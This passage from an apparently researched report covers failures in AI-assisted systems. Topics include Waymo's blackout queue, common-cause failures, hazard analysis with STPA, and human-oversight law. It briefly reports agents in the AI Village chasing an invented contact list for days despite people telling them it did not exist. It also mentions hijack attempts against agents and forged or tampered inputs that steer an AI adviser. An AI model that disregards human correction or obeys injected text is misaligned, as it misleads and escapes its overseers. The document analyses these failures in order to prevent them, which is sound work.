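- Wait for the newest request: 300 / 40 = 7.5 minutes

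Staff in this example can handle 80% of the demand, but after half an hour every car that asks for help blocks a junction for several minutes, which adds to the traffic. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. That is hard if the software and the staff deal with each car separately.

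The delays also affected emergency services. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and in one case waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told city supervisors at a hearing in March that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers on that line. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

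Waymo described the problem more mildly than the city did. In January, a Waymo representative said its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances," according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The filing mentions only two cars that first responders had to move. These statements don't contradict the city's, but a count of moved cars doesn't include the time an ambulance spent waiting.

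SFCTA writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo reported 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. SFCTA seems to have counted stops as cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, so somebody had to retrieve it in at most 63 cases. That matches the city's count of at least 63 retrievals.

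### What Waymo changed

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems mostly right, because stopping to ask is a sensible rule for one uncertain car and became harmful because hundreds of cars followed it at once. But the driving software was also part of the problem, since cars that were better at judging a dark junction would have sent fewer requests.

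Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that it can respond sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports a manager's statement that cars with this information don't need to contact remote staff at dark signals.

These changes address the cause directly, since fewer requests mean a shorter queue. They also replace many separate checks with one message to the whole fleet, so an error in that message could affect every car that receives it. The changes are specific to power cuts, and an earthquake or a flood could cause a surge of requests for other reasons or disable the mobile networks that cars use to reach staff.

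Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require backup capacity for catastrophic failures (interviewed in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025)). Waymo refused to tell the supervisors how many remote staff it has for each car, so outsiders can't judge how much backup it would need.

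### Safeguards that fail together

Waymo could normally answer its cars' requests for help because the cars rarely needed help at the same time. During the power cut, many cars needed help at once, and the outage hit Waymo's own facilities as well as the traffic lights. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, quotes a nuclear industry definition in which two or more components are in a failed state at about the same time as a direct result of a shared cause.

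Common causes matter most where a company relies on a second safeguard to catch what the first one misses. If each safeguard fails 5% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. The beta-factor model corrects this for shared causes:

Q = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

Here q is the chance that one safeguard fails, and β is the share of its failures that come from a cause affecting both. The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. With q = 0.05 and β = 0.1:

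Q = 0.1 × 0.05 + (0.9 × 0.05)² = 0.005 + 0.002 ≈ 0.7%

Although only a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause, both safeguards fail together nearly three times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The formula also shows which improvements would help most.

| Arrangement | Chance that all safeguards fail |
| --- | --- |
| Two safeguards, no shared causes | 0.25% |
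| Two safeguards, β = 0.1 | 0.70% |
| Three safeguards, β = 0.1 | 0.51% |
| Two safeguards, β = 0.05 | 0.48% |
| Two safeguards, β = 0.5 | 2.56% |

The third row assumes that the shared cause defeats all three safeguards. Under that assumption, adding more safeguards cannot bring the risk below βq, which is 0.5% here. Halving the overlap between two safeguards reduces the risk slightly more than adding a third.

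These numbers are only illustrations. Engineers estimate β for valves and sensors from long operating records, and few such records exist for AI. The value also depends on the situation, as San Francisco's power cut showed. But looking at what the safeguards share often reveals where β must be high.

| Shared element | How the safeguards fail together | What would separate them |
| --- | --- | --- |
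| AI model | Both accept the same wrong answer | A fixed rule or a different kind of check |
| Cloud provider | Both stop working at once | A fallback that runs on site |
| Data feed | Both work correctly from the same wrong value | A second sensor with its own connection |

A cloud failure is usually the easiest shared failure to notice, because the service stops. The Cloudflare outage of November 2025 affected both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a company that used one as a backup for the other might have lost both, but it would have known immediately. A fault in a model or data feed shared by two safeguards is more dangerous, because both safeguards keep running and produce matching results.

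Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked a wrong answer at random would match a third of the time. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks, though the 60% is not a value for β because it leaves out how often both models are wrong.

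### Errors passed between agents

Reid and colleagues' framework, written for the Australian government, covers AI agents that interact with each other, including agents that belong to different organisations. It distinguishes between systems that one organisation controls, systems in which several organisations follow agreed rules, and the open internet, where nobody is in charge. A company becomes less able to see or correct what goes wrong with each step from the first to the third.

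Companies consulted in 2026 rarely connected agents to each other on purpose, apart from coding agents that hand parts of a job to helpers. But a company can become part of a larger system without choosing to. If a customer sends their own agent to deal with the company's customer service agent, two agents with different owners are negotiating, and the company may not know.

An error spreads through such a system when one agent treats another's output as fact. If each handoff adds an error 2% of the time and nobody catches any, the chance of at least one error after ten handoffs is:

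1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

In Barrak's study of a planner, an executor and a critic, later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors, and a flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure.

In mid-2025, an error spread between agents in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share files and a group chat, even though the agents ran on models from different companies. While four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name, which other agents took as proof that the list was real. They searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist, and each agent spent more than eight hours on it before a person ended the search.

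Reid and colleagues mainly recommend structured handoffs, in which an agent fills in fixed fields instead of writing a free-form message. If the departure airport field is empty, a booking agent stops and asks, when it might otherwise have guessed. A form would not have exposed the false contact list, because an agent can enter an invented fact in the correct field. Two organisations can also interpret the same field differently, for example if one takes "deadline" to mean the dispatch date and the other the arrival date.

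### Agents that act faster than people can review

Linked agents can produce more decisions than people have time to check, even when no reviewer is tired. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the work exceeds it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. But waiting can itself cause harm, as it did when Waymo's cars in San Francisco waited for human review, although those cars were not language-model agents. A limit on reviewers' load therefore works only if the agents can pause safely, as a car can at the kerb but not in the middle of a junction.

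Speed matters more between organisations, because one side can't cancel a deal alone once the other has shipped the goods. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets a purchasing agent spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal at a price above the new limit. Checking the limit again before payment would prevent this, and a cooling-off period would give someone time to reverse the deal.

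The framework mixes real events with simulations and invented examples like this one, and they deserve different weight.

| Failure | Evidence | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents build on an invented fact | The AI Village contact list | Observed in a public experiment |
| Posts try to take over agents that read them | 506 attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents | Observed attempts; the count doesn't show how many worked |
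| Pricing programs settle on higher prices without communicating | Margins up about 36% where two or three German petrol stations competed | Observed, but not with language models |
| Agents use up a resource they share | Language models managing simulated fisheries and pastures in a test called GovSim | Simulated |
| An agent overspends after its limit changes | The purchasing example | Invented |

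The petrol stations are probably the best evidence that separately owned programs can cause harm together in a real market. They also show that this doesn't require advanced AI. The evidence about language-model agents comes mostly from experiments and from platforms built for agents, where mistakes have minor consequences, so it shows how these failures happen but not how common they will be in business.

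### Who owns a failure

When a chain of agents causes harm, investigators may be unable to tell whose agent was responsible. Reid and colleagues give three reasons. The records may be incomplete, or complete but so long that nobody can find the decisive step. There may also be no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better records help with the first two problems, but in the third case investigators can at most hold all the participants jointly responsible.

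Records are worse when a failure crosses between companies, because each company logs only its own side. Even when the agent is known, the person behind it may not be, for instance if several employees' agents use the same account. After the PocketOS deletion, PocketOS and Railway disagreed about what the token allowed, even though only one agent was involved.

Reid and colleagues propose that companies give every agent an identity tied to a named owner, and that each company cryptographically sign the records of what its agents do, so that nobody can alter them later without detection. A signature proves that a company stands by a record, but the record may still be false. A marketplace could require both measures as a condition of entry, but nobody can require them on the open internet, where a company's agent may have to deal with agents whose owners have kept no records.

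## Methods for finding these hazards before deployment

Because failures that cross company boundaries are hard to trace afterwards, it is better to look for hazards before anyone relies on the system. Developers usually start by testing the model. If it recommends chemical doses at a water plant, they might feed it past sensor readings and compare its answers with the doses experts would choose. But in such a test the readings arrive on time, nobody has tampered with them, and nobody has to act on the answer. Even a perfect score doesn't show what would happen if a sensor froze, someone forged a message, or the operator was dealing with six other alarms.

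*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an example that does not involve AI. Car ferries in Washington state once came to a standstill because rental cars could not drive off them. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off, as every car on a ferry does. The device worked as intended, so testing it alone would have found nothing wrong.

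Engineers have older methods for tracing how a fault in one part affects the rest. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each component might fail and work out the consequences. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back through the combinations of events that could cause it. Leveson and Thomas argue that these methods suit machinery whose parts fail independently, but work less well when parts affect each other through feedback or behave differently together than alone. An FMEA of the anti-theft device would miss the hazard because it would list the ways the device could break, and the hazard arose without the device breaking.

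### STPA at an imaginary water plant

In Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts look for commands that would be dangerous, then for reasons a person or machine might give them. This example uses an invented plant that adds chlorine to river water to kill germs. Its numbers and rules are also invented, and a real analysis would be far longer. An AI adviser reads the sensors, shift notes and messages from suppliers, then recommends a dose. The operator accepts or rejects the recommendation, and an ordinary controller runs the pump.

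The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, in this case illness among the plant's customers. They then identify the hazards, which must be states of the plant that its designers can control. Here the two hazards are treated water with too little chlorine and treated water with too much. The analysts exclude cloudy river water because nobody at the plant can prevent the storms that cause it. They also exclude a broken sensor because it is only one possible cause of a hazard, and starting from causes makes it easy to overlook others. Reversing the two hazards gives the first constraint, that the chlorine level must stay between a minimum and a maximum.

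Next, the analysts draw who controls what, and how each controller learns the result.

| Controller | What it controls | Command | Feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plant manager | Operator | Procedures and staffing | Incident reports |
| AI adviser | Operator's choice of dose, indirectly | Recommended dose | Sensor readings, shift notes, supplier messages |
| Operator | Dosing controller | Dose setting | Screen, alarms, laboratory samples |
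| Dosing controller | Pump | Pump speed | Pump flow, chlorine sensor |

A recommendation that the operator nearly always accepts works much like a command, so it is worth analysing as one, even though the adviser has no authority over anyone and strictly speaking only supplies information. Leveson and Thomas say that choosing between these classifications rarely changes the results, because a later step covers missing and late information anyway.

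Drawing the structure can reveal a flaw before any further analysis. Here, the adviser is not told whether the operator accepted its last recommendation, so it might calculate the next dose as if the operator had.

The analysts then consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe. The controller might not give it when the plant needs it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or too late. Leveson and Thomas call these four types "provably complete". Even if every unsafe command fits one of them, analysts can still miss the situation that makes a command unsafe.

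Finally, the analysts work back from each unsafe action to its possible causes, including anything an attacker could do, and write constraints to prevent it. These are four of the results for the imaginary plant:

| Type | Unsafe action | Cause | Constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not given | The adviser does not recommend a higher dose when the river turns cloudy | Stale data: the sensor has stopped sending, and the data store keeps supplying its last reading | The adviser must stop advising and sound an alarm if any measurement is more than five minutes old |
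| Given wrongly | The adviser recommends halving the dose while the river is cloudy | Hostile input: a forged supplier message claims that the latest chlorine is twice as strong | Text from outside must not affect the dose; the chlorine's strength must come from the plant's own tests |
| Wrong time or order | The operator accepts a large increase before checking a second sensor | Hurried operator: several alarms sound at once | The software must hold any change of more than 20% until a second sensor supports it |
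| Wrong duration | The dosing controller keeps using a high storm dose after the river clears | Failed link: the operator's command to lower the dose never arrives, but the screen shows the dose requested | A storm dose must expire after 30 minutes unless the operator renews it, and the screen must show the measured dose |

These constraints depend on the harness, the operator's screen and the dosing controller, and don't require a more accurate model. After a storm dose expires, the controller would go back to adjusting the pump based on its own chlorine sensor.

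The unsafe actions are described in terms of the river's real state, while the causes explain why the adviser or operator misjudged it. Leveson and Thomas insist on this separation because controllers act on a model of the world that may be wrong. The software on the Mars Polar Lander, for example, treated a false signal from the landing legs as touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

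Constraints can create new hazards. Holding a large increase protects customers from an overdose, but if the river is cloudy and the second sensor is broken, the hold leaves them with too little chlorine. The analysts must therefore check the hold against the same four types. They might let the dose rise partway immediately, or have someone take a sample if the second sensor does not respond within ten minutes.

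STPA and related methods can also reveal gaps in how a company is run. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three such methods to a typical AI company, reconstructed from public documents, that uses a coding agent internally. They found that somebody had authority to expand the agent's use before an audit, but nobody had authority to restrict it. They also found controls that would fail if they acted too late, such as monitoring that might take 30 minutes to respond to a fast agent. Real companies may have filled these gaps without publishing the details, so the findings mainly show what outsiders can't check.

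### Examining each exchange between person and machine

STPA doesn't specify how AI output tends to go wrong. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a narrower method that does. It has five steps:

1. Draw the activities and decisions of the person and the machine side by side.
2. Mark every point where one passes something to the other.
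3. Check each of these points against general lists of what can go wrong.
4. Rewrite the relevant entries for the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

One list concerns what the person intends. Use means relying on the output as the designer planned. Misuse means relying on it in some other way, disuse means ignoring it, and abuse would presumably mean deliberately turning it to a purpose the designer ruled out. The other list covers faults in the machine's output:

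- Accuracy: how often is the output acceptable?
- Bias: do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern?
- Variability: does the same input produce different outputs?
- Stability: does a small change in the input produce a large change in the output?
- Uncertainty: does the system take account of doubtful inputs and report its own confidence?
- Robustness: does performance decline gradually near the limits of what the system was designed for?

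The worked example is an imaginary AI that recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. It draws on a December 2023 incident in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft with a fuel emergency sooner. In the example, the controller can't understand a recommendation in time, perhaps because the data is unusual or because an unstable system keeps changing the sequence. After several such episodes, the controller might start to ignore the AI (disuse) or follow it without understanding it (misuse).

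Asking the question about stability at the water plant could reveal that the adviser switches between two doses whenever the river's cloudiness crosses a threshold. An operator who saw this every few minutes might stop reading the recommendations. One remedy is to require a clear change in cloudiness before the adviser changes its recommendation. Another is to watch for operators who suddenly accept or reject nearly every recommendation.

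Larwood and colleagues say that their lists are incomplete and that their method is meant to supplement ordinary safety engineering. They illustrate the method but don't test whether analysts who use it find more hazards than analysts who don't.

### How STPA compares with older methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, and took much less time and money. They developed and teach the method, so independent evidence is important.

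The best available experiment gives partial support. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used each method once to list safety requirements for the software in a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning).

| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
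| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure recall, but the three shares add up to 100%, so they compare how much the groups wrote down and can't measure how many requirements no group found. STPA took longest, contrary to the handbook's claim about cost, although it produced about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA. Most of the students were new to safety analysis, and each method had only three group sessions.

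Leveson and others used STPA to reanalyse a single example from the aviation guideline ARP 4761, an aircraft's wheel brakes, and reported that it found hazards the guideline's methods had omitted. Ladkin (2014), in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, accepted that engineers need better methods than the traditional ones, but warned against generalising too far from this result.

A pilot study at Google is closer to ordinary industrial use. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that two engineers worked on the study part-time for five months and found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for a small effort, but the estimate relies on hindsight.

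These results justify using STPA on systems with a lot of software and human judgement, but not dropping the older methods, which still suit components that wear out, such as pumps and valves. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), which concerns an AI system that informs industrial operators, also treats STPA as a complement to traditional techniques.

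### Missing probabilities, different analysts and changing models

STPA produces no probabilities, which makes it harder for a plant that can't afford to fix every hazard at once to decide which to fix first. Leveson and Thomas reply that nobody can know the likelihood of a software design error before the design exists, and that people are bad at estimating the chance of unusual events. In one example, a manufacturer calculated that a type of aircraft battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. They also say that engineers on real projects have dismissed plausible hazards as extremely unlikely. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, Leveson adds that past data predict the future poorly because systems and their use change.

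This is a good argument against invented numbers, but analysts still have to set priorities. They can rank STPA's results by the severity of the losses they lead to, but this doesn't account for frequency. Khlaaf also rejects random failure rates for AI, but still rates hazards by likelihood as well as severity. One example rates harmful bias in a language model's output as "occasional", with a probability between 0.001 and 0.1. A range that broad is often enough to decide what to fix first, and the plant can narrow it with measurements from its own use.

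Another objection is that the results depend on who does the analysis. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) reports that engineers who used the method liked its structure, but found that completeness still depended on the participants' expertise and imagination, as with other methods. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would draw different control structures and find different hazards, but reply that the method records these judgements so that others can examine them. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to write down causes, partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

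Both replies help reviewers notice a bad assumption, but neither ensures that anyone thinks of the forged supplier message. Two teams working separately would be more likely to think of it, but would cost roughly twice as much.

An analysis can also become outdated when a supplier updates the model. Leveson and Thomas note that STPA links each constraint to an unsafe action, each unsafe action to a hazard, and each hazard to a loss, so engineers can find what a change affects without starting again. At the water plant, the five-minute limit on the age of measurements would still apply after most updates. But if the new adviser could also search the web, the analysts would need to recheck every cause involving hostile input.

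This method works only if someone tells the analysts what changed. Khlaaf recommends defining in advance the conditions under which an AI system is supposed to work, which would give the plant a standard for judging an update. Carlucci and colleagues want companies to keep checking that safeguards still work, because ordinary variations in daily work can weaken them even when no single control fails.

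*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with DeepSTPA, an extension that also covers how developers build a machine-learning model and how its parts work. DeepSTPA identified more hazards but was more complex and took longer, which could be a problem for a team that has to repeat the analysis after every update.

### What a safety case adds

STPA gives the plant a list of constraints, but not evidence that the finished system meets them. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It starts with an overall claim and breaks it into smaller claims that somebody can check.

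For the water plant, the overall claim might be that using the adviser does not make the drinking water unsafe. A smaller claim would be that the adviser never bases a recommended dose on old readings. The evidence could include the code that enforces the five-minute limit and tests where engineers cut off each sensor in turn. A regulator who doubted the claim could ask whether the tests covered a sensor that keeps sending the same number with a new time attached. The five-minute limit would not catch that fault, so the regulator would have found a missing constraint.

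A well-supported safety case can still leave out a hazard. Mylius argues that one can't provide a high level of assurance unless developers have looked for hazards systematically. In 2025, the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic method for identifying hazards.

Leveson and Thomas worry about assurance that starts after the design is finished. Fixing a serious flaw at that point is expensive, so engineers look for arguments that it doesn't need fixing, or tell operators to watch for it. A safety case could become a collection of such arguments. The risk is lower if work on the case begins alongside the design and someone independent can reject it.

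### When an AI drafts the hazard analysis

Hazard analysis is slow, and language models can produce a first draft in minutes. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that an engineer who starts from such a draft may look for fewer hazards than one who starts without one. The draft influences which kinds of hazard the engineer thinks matter, and checking its entries leaves less time to look for others. Engineers may also doubt any hazard that the AI did not mention, and managers who see how quickly the draft appeared may shorten the schedule.

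Siddique estimates the combined effect with a simple model, which assumes that an engineer alone would find 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. Four factors then reduce the engineer's chance of finding each hazard that the AI missed: 0.8 for the narrower view, 0.3 for the time left to explore, 0.7 for self-doubt and 0.6 for the shorter schedule.

Share found = 0.65 + 0.35 × (0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.68

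The engineer and the AI together find 68% of hazards, compared with 85% for the engineer alone. This result depends on the four factors, which Siddique assumed rather than measured. Under those assumptions, the engineer would find only 9% of the hazards missing from the draft, which seems extreme.

Siddique contrasts this 68% with 88% when people and the AI work separately and then combine their lists. But the 88% assumes three people, while the 68% assumes one. With three people, the formula for starting from the AI's draft gives 73%, so part of the gap comes from the extra people. The formula for separate work is also doubtful. With one person, it gives 84%, less than the 85% that person would find alone, even though adding the AI's list can't remove any hazards.

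The calculations are therefore weak evidence, but the argument fits the research on automation bias. Two studies that Siddique cites also give it some support. In one, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA. In the other, 758 consultants did 19 percentage points worse with AI on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Newer models probably write better drafts, and a good enough draft would outweigh the narrowing. Siddique calculates that an AI would have to find 74% of the hazards to break even, but the paper's own formula and numbers give about 84%.

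A sensible precaution is for the engineer to finish a list of hazards before asking the AI what is missing. Deciding first did not help doctors in the heartbeat experiment, because they had to choose between their own answer and the AI's. An engineer can add the AI's suggestions without removing any of their own. Siddique's model gives this arrangement 90%, again with assumed numbers.

The drafting tool can introduce hazards too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such a tool and found several, including a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report released with unresolved errors.

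### What only trials can show

An analyst can predict that a hurried operator might accept a bad recommendation, but not how often. Measuring the frequency requires a trial like Anthropic's, which inserted dangerous commands among approval prompts. The water plant could run a similar test in a simulator, with its own operators, normal staffing and the usual alarms. Analysts could use STPA to choose which faults to introduce, such as a frozen sensor, a forged message or a broken link to the pump.

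If 20 operators in a small trial each faced a frozen sensor once and all noticed it, the true rate of missing it could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. Operators in a simulator may also be more alert than in the fifth hour of a night shift. For AI systems that keep information between sessions, Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that safety cases include measurements taken over time in realistic work, which would show whether attention declines as people get used to the system.

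A gradual rollout can reveal hazards that nobody thought to test for. The plant might first run the adviser with its recommendations hidden from operators and compare them with the doses the operators chose. It could then show the recommendations to one shift, keeping the old procedure as a fallback, and expand only if the results were good. This would test the adviser on real data, including whatever people write in the shift notes.

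However, a trial period without problems is weak evidence about rare events. If severe storms arrive at random about twice a year, a 90-day trial has a 61% chance of seeing none. A small rollout can also miss problems that appear only at scale, such as the backlog of requests from Waymo's cars in San Francisco. The plant would need to simulate a storm as well, with several sensors failing together and only the normal night crew on duty.

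## Legal duties and responsibility for human oversight

If the hurried operator at the imaginary water plant accepts a dangerous dose, investigators will want to know whether the operator, the plant or the company that built the AI adviser was responsible. Many laws and policies address this in advance by requiring someone to oversee the system. They set different duties for the maker, the employer and the overseer, and few require evidence that the overseer can catch the system's errors.

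### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act applies its main oversight rules only to high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in the act, such as ranking job applicants or judging creditworthiness, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

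Article 14 covers design. As set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, it requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
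- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

A stop button that leaves a car in the middle of a junction would not meet the safe-state condition. The power to reverse an output is less useful, because an overseer can cancel a decision but cannot always undo its effects.

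A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate, and those are probably the uses in which a false match does the most harm.

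Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias, but it requires only that providers enable overseers to stay aware of it. Awareness seems to be a weak protection, since doctors trained to evaluate chatbots critically still did worse when some of the advice was wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the focus on providers neglects design and context, which also cause the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether a manual mentions automation bias, but not whether a busy reviewer is thinking about it.

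Deployers largely determine workload, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out their duties. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must ensure any input data they control is relevant and representative, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. They must report serious incidents immediately.

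These duties fall on the company or public body. Neither article puts a separate duty on the individual overseer, who answers to an employer and to ordinary law. Neither sets a minimum for the errors overseers must catch or the time they should have for each case. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart can show who has authority, but not whether that person has the time or skill to use it.

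### When the rules apply, and to what

As of December 2026, neither article applies. Both were due to take effect for the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law the EU published on 24 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the main reasons.

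If the systems described so far operated in the EU, the two articles would cover only some of them.

| System | Do Articles 14 and 26 apply? | Starting date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser on chlorine doses | Probably, as a safety component of a water supply | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that marks possible polyps | Probably, as a medical device that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Tesla's Autopilot | Not directly, because vehicles have their own safety law | None |
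| Coding agent | Usually not, because software development is not a listed use | None |
| Patriot or Maven | No, because the act exempts military systems | None |

The PocketOS deletion, the Tempe crash and the Minab strike would therefore all have fallen outside the act's oversight rules, wherever they had happened.

Older systems get a further exemption. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption may not last long for products that change often, depending largely on whether regulators treat a new version of the underlying model as a significant change.

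The amending law also weakened the act's general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it. Article 26 still contains the stronger requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent and trained.

### Rules for military systems

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated in January 2023. The directive requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, so a crew may still run an air defence system in automatic mode.

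The directive is more specific about equipment, calling for realistic testing and for controls that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status. Such controls might have prevented the mode confusion that led to the loss of the Navy F/A-18 in 2003. Unlike the AI Act, the directive also puts duties on individuals. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reports that anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

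This wording may change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

Critics of the directive want different things from a revision. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone or missile that strikes them. Just Security would keep the existing categories and tighten them. The broader definition seems to fit the war in Iran better, because a person can launch every missile and still depend on software to choose the targets. US senator Gallego (2026) is more worried about haste, and warned the defence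 secretary about any revision that shortens testing or limits the judgement of commanders and operators.

An AI developer that wants stricter human control than the government requires may struggle to get it by contract. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes coercive measures that the Pentagon took against Anthropic in February and March 2026, after it refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

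Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by October 2024. As Kahn and colleagues note, it says states should train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". This goes further than the awareness in Article 14, because the training is meant to reduce the bias. But the declaration isn't binding, and it doesn't require states to test whether the training works. A May 2025 draft by UN experts is broader and calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias, which could include changes to equipment and procedures.

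On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text. The governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

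### Green's case against requiring human oversight

The most influential criticism of such rules, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), came before most of them. In it, Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies from around the world. These policies typically let a government use an algorithm for serious decisions, such as who gets bail or benefits, as long as a person reviews its output or makes the final choice.

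Green argues that people can't oversee algorithms the way the policies assume. They follow wrong advice and overrule right advice, and they may do so in ways that disadvantage particular groups. Green also argues that requiring human oversight does harm, because it makes a flawed algorithm look safe. An agency can answer complaints by saying that a human makes the final decision, and both the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame frontline staff when a decision goes badly.

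Britain's English-test case fits this description. The software's results were implausible, but because people had reviewed them, the list of supposed cheats that the government received looked as if somebody had checked it.

Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to show that using one is appropriate at all and that evidence supports its planned form of oversight. The public or its representatives would then review that case before approving the algorithm.

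The first of three main replies is that oversight preserves accountability. Someone who loses a benefit can question an official, ask for reasons and appeal, none of which is possible with a risk score. This is a good reason to keep officials who can explain and change decisions, but a weaker reason to have someone glance at every case beforehand, because an agency can be accountable without that step.

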